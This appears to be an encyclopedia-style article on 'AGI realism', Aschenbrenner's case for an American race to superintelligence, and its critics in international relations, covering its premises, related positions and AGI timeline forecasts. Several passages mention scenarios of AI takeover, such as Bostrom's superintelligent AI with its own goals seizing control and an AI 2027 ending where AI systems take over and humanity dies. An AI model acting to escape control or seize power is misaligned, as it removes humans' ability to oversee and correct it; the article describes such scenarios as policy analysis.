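# AGI realism in AI strategy and its critics in international relations

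## What AGI realism claims

AGI (artificial general intelligence) realism is the view that AI far more capable than any human is coming soon, that the first country to build it will dominate the others militarily, and that this country must therefore be the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner named the view and set it out in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had worked at OpenAI on the team responsible for keeping superhuman AI under control, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Two months after the essays were released, Kannegieter (2024) objected in the national security publication Lawfare that the forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Scholars of war and international politics have since disputed most of the view's other claims, including the military value of a technical lead and the idea that American dominance would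 bring peace.

Aschenbrenner introduces the name "AGI realism" in his closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, as a third position between two camps he rejects. The "doomers" expect AI to end in catastrophe and want to pause it. He credits them with seeing AGI coming early, but thinks their proposals are unworkable and that they ignore the threat from authoritarian governments. The accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. He agrees that progress must continue, but argues that people who deny the risks are in effect denying AGI, because AI would be that harmless only if it never got beyond chatbots.

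Leopold Aschenbrenner's AGI realism has three tenets. The first is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, since it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built. The second is that America must lead. The third is that "we need to not screw it up," because people could use the new weapons to annihilate each other or could lose control of the AI systems themselves. He thinks people can manage these dangers, but not by improvising.

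American leadership, in this view, rules out a pause. It requires the United States to generate much more electricity, so that companies can build the largest computing clusters there and not in Gulf monarchies. It also requires AI companies to have much tighter security, so that China cannot steal their work, and to put the national interest first. The warning about dangers also shapes the policy, because Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the United States can use some of it to work on safety.

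### The basic terms

AGI usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map". The complaint is fair, since a forecast of AGI by a given year means little without a definition. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner defines it as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. His example is a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, learns how it operates like any new employee, and completes a project after several weeks of working alone. A system could pass that test and still be poor at running a robot, but this hardly matters for his argument, because automated AI research is what leads to the other developments he predicts.

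Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gave an early, narrow example. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that no human expert would have considered but that turned out to be brilliant. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine AI surpassing experts in the same way in physics, software and weapons design.

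In this account, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates its scale by assuming that by 2027 the industry will have tens of millions of AI chips of the standard then common. At 2024 prices, they could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match roughly 200 million people thinking around the clock. If half the chips were reserved for experiments, the rest could run about 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human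 researchers at a leading laboratory.

He estimates that research would go ten times faster, not a million times, because experiments need computing power and adding researchers does not add more of it. Algorithms have been getting more efficient by a factor of ten roughly every two years, or 100,000 over a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make a decade of that progress in a year or less.

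Transformative AI is a broader category that covers any AI whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Aschenbrenner reproduces the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 860 years to double under farming and 15 under modern industry. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Aschenbrenner considers possible after superintelligence, would double output in under three years. AI that produced such growth would count as transformative even if it never became fully superintelligent.

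A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who conquered an Aztec empire of several million with about 500 Spaniards. Aschenbrenner attributes the conquest to better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning. The comparison is loose, since Cortés overcame a single empire rather than all rivals at once, as the definition requires.

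### Realism in international relations

The term "realism" was already in use in the study of international relations, where it refers to a family of theories on which states without a common government must look to their own power and survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* (2010) describes it as a view that stresses the competitive and conflictual side of world politics, in contrast to liberalism, which tends to emphasise cooperation.

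Its starting point is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. Suppose the United States and China both promised to stop training larger AI systems, and one of them carried on in secret. The other could protest or retaliate, but no court or police force could make the first comply. EBSCO's *Neorealism (international relations)* notes that anarchy does not imply chaos, since states still have laws and procedures. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz derives two ideas from anarchy: self-help, meaning that each state has to provide for its own security, and balancing, meaning that states build up arms or join alliances against a power that grows too strong.

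Waltz's realism is a theory of how states behave that would apply equally in a world without computers, whereas Aschenbrenner's combines a forecast about a technology with a policy for one country. By "realism" he seems to mean facing facts about AGI. He defines it against doomers and accelerationists and doesn't appeal to the academic school.

Waltz and Aschenbrenner both distrust promises. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* summarizes Waltz as arguing that a state with no authority above it can never be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy. Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty on AI for much the same reason. But Waltz applies the point to all states, including democracies, while Aschenbrenner's case depends heavily on what kind of government gets superintelligence first, and he mostly trusts a coalition of democracies.

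Anyone who holds both views faces a larger problem. If states balance against concentrated power, an American monopoly on superintelligence should provoke more balancing than anything in modern history, and not only from China. How much this counts against the policy depends on the type of realism. Lecture slides from MIT distinguish defensive realists such as Waltz, who think states want enough power to be secure, from offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer, who think states want as much power as they can get. A defensive realist has a straightforward reason to reject the policy, since a state that seeks dominance may end up less safe. An offensive realist might think America is right to try, but would expect China to do nearly anything to prevent it.

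The end of Aschenbrenner's story is hard to reconcile with either version. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would have it promise China and others noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. No higher authority could hold the United States to that promise, and he rejects an earlier treaty because it would have the same defect. He replies that a rival that knows it has lost will have no better option. He may be right, but a government that sees this choice coming has a reason to act before it arrives, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions last-ditch military sabotage as something the offer is meant to avert.

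### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner never lays the view out as a single chain of reasoning. His grounds for it are spread over several chapters, and some links he leaves to the reader. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one actor does.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
3. The leader can make the lead last.
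4. China will race for it.
5. No agreement to slow down would hold.
6. An American lead is safer than the alternatives.

Conclusion: the United States must get there first.

The date in premise 1 comes from Aschenbrenner, who calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects superintelligence by the end of the decade. He bases this on steady trends in computing power and algorithms, and on the gains from giving models tools and more time to think. The second half of the premise is a reconstruction. The closest he comes to stating it is quoting James Chadwick, the British physicist, who recalled realising in 1941 that some country was bound to build a nuclear bomb. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner does call it inevitable that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He describes this as a prediction, not a recommendation, although he also argues at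 length that no other arrangement would be sane.

He states Premise 2 outright and defends it at greatest length, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on competition with China. He argues that billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He extends this argument to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could stop any remaining missiles. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

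Premise 3 has the least support in his text. He remarks, while discussing treaties, that falling months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", and a footnote mentions a limited window before someone pulls away irreversibly. He gives no separate argument for the premise, though the policy depends on it. An American regime to stop the spread of superintelligence has to last as long as other countries are able to build it, which could be a very long time. If a decisive advantage expires after three years, its holder has three years in which to do something drastic, and after that it faces a rival with a grievance.

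On China, the text supports a slightly weaker claim than premise 4. Aschenbrenner argues that China can compete, by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms, but he only recommends assuming that it will. He allows that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might stifle AI because it threatens the Party, but says he would not count on either. He also says he does not know the Party's intentions.

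He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" (premise 5), and he supports this by comparing two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. An agreement to hold no weapons, or one made while the technology is changing fast, is far more fragile, because a small secret programme can overturn the balance. He thinks an AI treaty would be fragile in this way. His claim is strongest for the period right around the arrival of superintelligence. In its weakest form, he says only that the odds of a good enough treaty are slim.

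Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for premise 6. The first is that a country two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure its systems are under control, which a country two months ahead could not do without losing its lead. The second is that a dictator with perfectly obedient robotic police and soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising, and could make his rule permanent. The first reason would favour any careful country with a large lead. Only the second favours the United States in particular, and it would be less reassuring to someone who worried that American institutions might give in to the same temptation. Aschenbrenner shares that worry and places his hopes in constitutional checks.

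These premises depend on one another, and most of all on premise 2. China has a reason to race because the prize is so large, and a signatory has a reason to cheat because a few months could decide everything, so anyone who doubts that a lead would be decisive should also be less sure of premises 4 and 5. Fully accepting that a lead would be decisive raises a different problem. As Aschenbrenner himself points out, if a short lead settles the matter for good, the side that is behind has a tremendous incentive to attack the leader's data centres first, which counts against premise 6.

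Aschenbrenner is more open about his uncertainty than his tone suggests. He writes that the error bars are large, that progress could stall if AI companies run out of training data, and that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. He presents the series as the single most likely scenario among a wide range, but the most likely scenario can still be improbable. If each of the six premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, all six would be true about 26 percent of the time. They are not independent, so the figure would be higher, but the whole scenario can still be much less likely than any one premise. A defender can answer that, with stakes this high, a one-in-four chance is enough to justify acting. That argument supports precautions that do little harm if the scenario is wrong, such as better security at AI companies, but it is weaker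 support for a race, which could cause a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

"National Security Is Not International Security" criticized AGI realism, using Aschenbrenner's term for the view. Conrad Kunadu, a student of international relations at Oxford, published the essay in February 2025 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He argued that winning the race would guarantee neither American hegemony nor international security, and that pursuing victory for its own sake could make a catastrophic war more likely.

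## Who holds the view, and in which versions

Aschenbrenner named AGI realism in 2024, but its central idea, that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, was already ten years old. Some people who accept this idea want the United States to build superintelligence first, while others with nearly the same forecast want every country to stop developing it.

### Before the name

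The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain one. His answer depended on the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. With a six-month lead, a project would complete a two-week takeoff more than five months before its nearest rival started. But it would be only a twentieth of the way through a ten-year takeoff when the rival started, and several projects would probably develop side by side. Bostrom thought a takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome.

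Bostrom also distinguished having such an advantage from using it. Using it fully would create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not create one. Bostrom thought a human government might hold back again, out of caution or conscience, but that a superintelligent AI with its own goals would have fewer reasons to. In much of his book, the front-runner that takes over is therefore the AI rather than the country that built it. Aschenbrenner's argument has the same structure, but his front-runner is a country.

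Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should race. The EA Forum's topic page *AI race* cites a 2016 paper in which he, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. It also cites a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik that contrasts international cooperation with an arms race, so the worry about racing is at least as old as Bostrom's term.

The broader idea of transformative AI reached effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, through the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 2016 the foundation used its definition of the term to explain why it was prioritizing AI risk in its grants. That definition concerns only the size of AI's effects, not which country gets such AI first or whether it wins wars. A donor could accept it and fund research on keeping AI under control without caring which country led.

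Some of the money nevertheless went to people who advise governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Open Philanthropy funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which both shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.) After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, three ideas became popular in the same policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first to have it would gain lasting dominance. Grants and shared employers are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of what persuaded the officials, who had other reasons to worry about China. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former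 head of Google, had already warned that America was unprepared for Chinese competition.

### Who accepts which premises

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known person with a view close to Aschenbrenner's. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its rivals. He credited the strategy to a RAND draft. As Transformer describes the strategy, authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share AI's economic benefits or face a superior military equipped with AI.

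Amodei makes a weaker claim about military power than Aschenbrenner does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", while Aschenbrenner writes of a decisive advantage. The difference matters because a superior military can still be deterred. NATO's conventional forces are stronger than Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still make NATO cautious. Amodei adds only that a lead might become durable.

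Amodei asks for more than Aschenbrenner in the final bargain with China. Once the United States had clearly won, Aschenbrenner would have it promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's coalition would use its position to promote democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party would presumably see as a threat to its existence. Aschenbrenner's offer seems better designed to persuade a losing rival to negotiate.

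*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates two claims that writers in this debate often conflate. The first is that racing serves a country's own interest, which a Chinese official could argue just as well for China. The second is that the world would be better off if a particular country won, which requires showing how each government would use its power. Amodei and Aschenbrenner make both claims, and the second relies heavily on American institutions.

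Dan Hendrycks, a leading AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence would be decisive, and use Aschenbrenner's comparison with the conquest of the Aztecs. But they reject a race for monopoly because they expect rivals to attack an American project before it succeeds. They propose that states instead deter each other by threatening sabotage. They also think a full-speed intelligence explosion would probably end with people losing control.

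Their proposal depends on premise 2 at least as much as Aschenbrenner's does, and it works only if Beijing believes that premise. The first premise that IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists for this kind of deterrence is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. A government that expected only to fall somewhat behind would have little reason to risk a war by attacking data centres.

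Wang's part in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a little surprising, because about six weeks before it appeared he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He did so in January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration. The two positions are compatible if winning means staying ahead without seeking a monopoly, but few readers of the advertisement would have guessed he meant that.

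*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed fictional forecast. Like Aschenbrenner's forecast, it describes rapid AI progress and a race between the United States and China. Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict the race without endorsing it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, though people sometimes read the forecast as support for racing. In one of its two endings, the race continues, the AI systems take over and humanity does not survive. In the other, the developers slow down in time.

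Advocates of a halt think the first of those endings is the likely one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the case for a halt on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since 2000. The paper compares four futures and bases one, a US National Project, on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writings. To succeed, such a project would have to keep its lead, keep powerful AI away from terrorists and avoid a war. It would also have to keep its own systems under control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone at home from using the AI to seize power. Failure at almost any of these could be catastrophic.

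Barnett and Scher rate the national project as high risk for loss of control, war and locking in a bad government, but low risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors. They would rather have governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it, possibly for decades. They rate such a halt as low risk on everything except lock-in. The ratings are their own judgments and, unsurprisingly, favor the option they prefer. They concede that a halt would be hard to implement and isn't a complete strategy, and that they may have misrepresented the other plans, which proponents often describe vaguely.

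The table compares these five positions with the six premises. Some entries are interpretations, since only Aschenbrenner addresses every premise.

| Holder | 1. It is coming soon regardless | 2. It is decisive | 3. The lead lasts | 4. China will race | 5. No agreement would hold | 6. An American lead is safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes, even against nuclear powers | Assumes so | Plans as if it will | Yes, until America has clearly won | Yes |
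| Amodei | Yes, though companies can slow the pace | Claims superiority | Possibly | Sees China as a serious contender | No, hopes for global coordination eventually | Yes, with democratic allies |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Soon, but rivals can delay it | Yes | Perhaps, if rivals let it form | Expects China at least to resist | Relies on threats more than trust | Not if America seeks a monopoly |
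| *AI 2027* | Yes, as a forecast | Yes, possibly for the AI | Not if the AI takes over | Yes, as a forecast | Depends on the ending | Takes no side |
| Barnett and Scher | Soon, unless governments stop it | Yes, but probably for the AI | Doubtful | A danger to avoid | No | No |

All five accept some form of premise 2. They disagree much more about premises 5 and 6, and about the unlisted claim that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it.

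### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups, two of which disagree about whether humans will keep control of superintelligence. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same technology on much the same schedule, but think humans will lose control of it and probably die out. The "replacement doctrine" covers everyone who expects AI to take over much human work while leaving countries and economies recognisable.

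On this account, Aschenbrenner's view is closer to that of the people he calls doomers than his tone suggests. He accepts that if nobody works out how to control superintelligent systems, there is no particular reason to expect them to keep obeying people, but he expects researchers to work it out in time. So the choice between racing and halting depends heavily on a technical forecast, about which experts in international relations have no special knowledge.

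As evidence for the three groups, Amadori and colleagues quote essays, interviews and social media posts in more than 160 footnotes, but they did not poll anyone or count how many experts belong to each group. They also reproduce some estimates, taken from a Wikipedia list, of the chance that AI causes human extinction. These range from zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95 percent, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Amodei's estimate is 10 to 25 percent, but it covers any civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse. The list does not show what a typical expert thinks.

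Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many people hedge between the doctrines, and name only Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and LeCun as people who fit one doctrine relatively well. They cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* both for the hope that democracies will turn an AI lead into lasting dominance and as an example of the replacement doctrine, in which nobody dominates. Since one essay can fit two doctrines, the scheme is more useful for classifying arguments than for classifying people.

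Signatures on a public statement are no better a guide to who holds which view, because a person can sign and then either race to build AGI or call for a halt. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers.

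The four authors are also participants in the argument. They work for ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn about superintelligence, and they end by calling for urgent international coordination. Their categories are still useful, but some of their generalisations need more support. They write that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon agree that people could not control it if they built it before solving the technical problem of control. That may well be true, but showing it would take a survey, and they only quote Yudkowsky and one other writer.

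### Changes of position in 2026

Amodei has changed his public position the most. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which he feared that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating the dangers of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

He had previously supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, but by June he wanted binding rules under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models and the government could block their release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had upended cybersecurity, proved that AI models were now tools of national strategic importance. He also warned that fully automated drone armies could help a government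 entrench itself by obeying unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. His warning covered the United States as well as its rivals, so his version of premise 6 depends on new legal limits at home.

In September, Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He has changed his mind about speed and about how much governments should regulate, but Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he still wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China. Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What* that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter.

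Other industry leaders backed him. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and adds that Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. Their support is recent, and how much development slows will be better evidence of what they believe.

Trump refused. Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which resembles Aschenbrenner's view. But parts of his administration had reached that conclusion without relying on the premises. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, when he was Trump's chief adviser on AI, winning meant that the world runs on American technology instead of China's. This is a contest for market share, so an argument against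 premise 2 does not affect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count it as a race to AGI, because they argue that a race needs a finish line and that there is none without a decisive advantage, just as there is no "GDP race".

### Effective altruism

Both advocates of AGI realism and some of its harshest critics have come from the effective altruism movement. Aschenbrenner helped found Columbia University's effective altruism group and later worked for a grant-making fund closely tied to the movement.

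Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against superintelligence, thinks people in AI safety have increasingly split. He says one camp believes that superintelligence is inevitable, so its own side should build it first and safely. He bases this account on people he has met rather than a survey, and he belongs to the opposing camp.

The first major attack on Aschenbrenner's essays to appear on the effective altruism movement's own forum came within weeks of their publication. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) argued that his account of a national security race helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. Readers' votes gave the post a net score of 238, which shows that many active users thought it worth reading, but not that a majority of effective altruists agreed with it.

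Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy runs against America's own security interests, regardless of ethics, and reported that some of its supporters privately call it "crush China". When someone shared the essay on the forum, the only commenter pointed out that Tegmark had written it. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also appeared on the forum. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why racing to build it is so dangerous.

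In the comments on *National Security Is Not International Security*, Kunadu's essay criticising AGI realism, one reader agreed with most of the argument but raised a difficult case. If one side's AI gave it the equivalent of centuries of technological progress, that side might disable an enemy's weapons and power grid at almost no cost. The reader did not see how to plan for that possibility without also trying to be first.

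Kunadu conceded that the point would hold if AGI became superintelligence very quickly, armed forces adopted it very quickly, and expanding their power to attack cost very little. He doubted the last condition would be met, at least for the first couple of years. Building huge numbers of drones and securing every data centre would still be expensive, so he expected the outcome of a war, even with China, to depend more on how much each side was willing to commit. But he wasn't very confident, and he agreed that no alternative he had seen looked great. The two disagreed mainly about how expensive it would be to fight with superintelligence, so their views were closer than the labels "realist" and "critic" suggest.

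Other members of the movement reject the forecast itself. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, also posted on the forum, predicts a crash that will destroy far more wealth than the failure of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors. Its author doubts that AGI is near and hopes the crash will lead people in the movement to examine how they came to believe it is.

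## Is advanced AI inevitable?

Premise 1 of the argument is that someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one actor does. People who call advanced AI inevitable often run together four claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It will come soon.
3. Someone will build it even if others abstain.
4. Its effects on society follow from its existence.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. No known law of physics rules it out, but nobody built it. A steady rise in AI performance is good evidence that AGI will come soon if companies keep trying, but not that they would keep trying if governments or customers turned against it. A technology can also work without having much effect. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the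 1900s and then declined for most of a century. The weapon and electric car examples come from Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on all four claims. If AGI is possible and close but not inevitable, racing to build it is a choice for the United States, and the people who make that choice are responsible for the consequences.

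### Whether AGI is possible, and how soon

Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". His reasons are that stories about AGI contradict themselves, that the people who tell them profit from exaggeration, and that computers lack something human intelligence depends on.

Lindsay's main example of contradiction is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others. Kissinger and his co-authors expect AI to become a key determinant of world order, but also call it an indiscriminately destabilising force. They expect leaders to lose trust in their best intelligence, but also expect machines to kill with great precision and little uncertainty. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false,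 Q must be true. Lindsay thinks this explains how AGI can support any prophecy. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs to prevent human extinction, while the investor Peter Thiel fears that people like Yudkowsky will bring about a global tyranny.

None of Kissinger's pairs is a logical contradiction, however. A technology can cause upheaval before it brings a new order, and an army can precisely hit targets it chose using forged intelligence. Lindsay does show that the book's forecast is vague, which is a fault, but a vague forecast can still be partly right.

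The argument about incentives is better. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Companies that need this money gain if investors believe AGI is near, and the safety rules that some of them support would make it harder for newcomers to compete. Defence contractors can sell weapons by warning that China or Russia will win the race. Lindsay calls much of the resulting talk "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech intended to persuade by people who don't care whether it is true. These incentives are a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about next year's models, but a much weaker reason to discount what outsiders measure.

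His near-zero estimate rests mostly on the third argument, which he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of today's language models, which he says can't make moral or institutional commitments in a social world. He admits that a short essay can't do the issue justice. Even if he is right about commitment, it isn't clear why an automated researcher would need to care about its results to produce them, since AlphaGo didn't need to care about winning to win. Lindsay also defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area of cognition. Aschenbrenner needs only a system that can do AI research, so the near-zero estimate could be far too low for his AGI even if it is right for Lindsay's.

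Regardless of the estimate, Lindsay also worries that a rapid retreat from AI could set off a financial crisis, and that armies that expect too much of AI could stumble into long wars that it doesn't win for them. He is more concerned about the politics of 2027 than about AGI arriving that year.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed predictions of when AGI would arrive but left open the possibility that it would. He argued that language models couldn't reason, that companies might run out of good public training data by about 2028, and that nobody had a solution to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. He didn't call any of these problems inherently unsolvable. Some of his evidence is now out of date. In July 2024 the best model scored 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on which people averaged 84 percent. By 2026 the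 ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In March 2026 the foundation released a much harder version, ARC-AGI-3. People can solve it completely, but the best model at the time scored about half a percent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. That seems right, since a puzzle score is poor evidence that a system can do a job.

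METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to real work: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, at which a model fails half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the figure at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kannegieter had acknowledged that AI was making impressive gains, but argued that the remaining problems would take new tools and more time to solve, which made AGI by 2027 doubtful. The trend weakens that argument because long tasks require some reasoning, but it does not refute it, because a model that fails half of them is still too unreliable for important work.

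Forecasters who have seen these trends still disagree by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. Lindsay's point about incentives applies to Clark. Forecasts on the site Metaculus, as listed in July 2026, were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a fuller one.

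The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found that forecasters expected AGI much later. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

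Even these slower forecasts are well above Lindsay's zero. But if they are right, Aschenbrenner is wrong about the urgency. That would matter, Kannegieter explains, because a government that believes the contest will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. An extra decade would allow time for safety research and for building trust between countries.

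Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war, now runs AI at Meta. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in a 2026 post he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. These statements are consistent, because a person can expect companies to build superintelligence soon and also think they could decide not to.

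### Competition as the reason someone will build it

The best argument that people could not decide against building advanced AI comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He developed it in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and later explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many historians and sociologists of technology think nobody serious holds this view. When they study an invention closely, they find people arguing, changing their minds and following dead ends. Dafoe accepts these findings but thinks close study misses patterns visible only over centuries. In his analogy, wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a lake, but someone who noticed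 that the sea rises and falls with the Moon would also be right, even without knowing why.

Dafoe argues that competition pushes societies to adopt new technologies. Suppose several societies are free to ignore a new technology, but one adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others must then adopt it too, or lose resources to the society that did. In the end nearly every surviving society uses the technology, though perhaps none of them wanted a world in which everyone did. Dafoe says technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This can happen without fighting, because leaders can foresee the pressure and adapt in advance.

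His main historical case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and gave the Japanese white flags so they could ask him to stop firing. He said he would return in a year with more ships. Within about 15 years a new government had taken power and was importing Western industry as fast as it could.

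Maas lists the same firearms ban as an example of successful restraint. Both readings are fair. Japan could not do without modern weapons forever, but the ban lasted 200 years, and an AI pause even a tenth as long would prove Aschenbrenner's forecast wrong.

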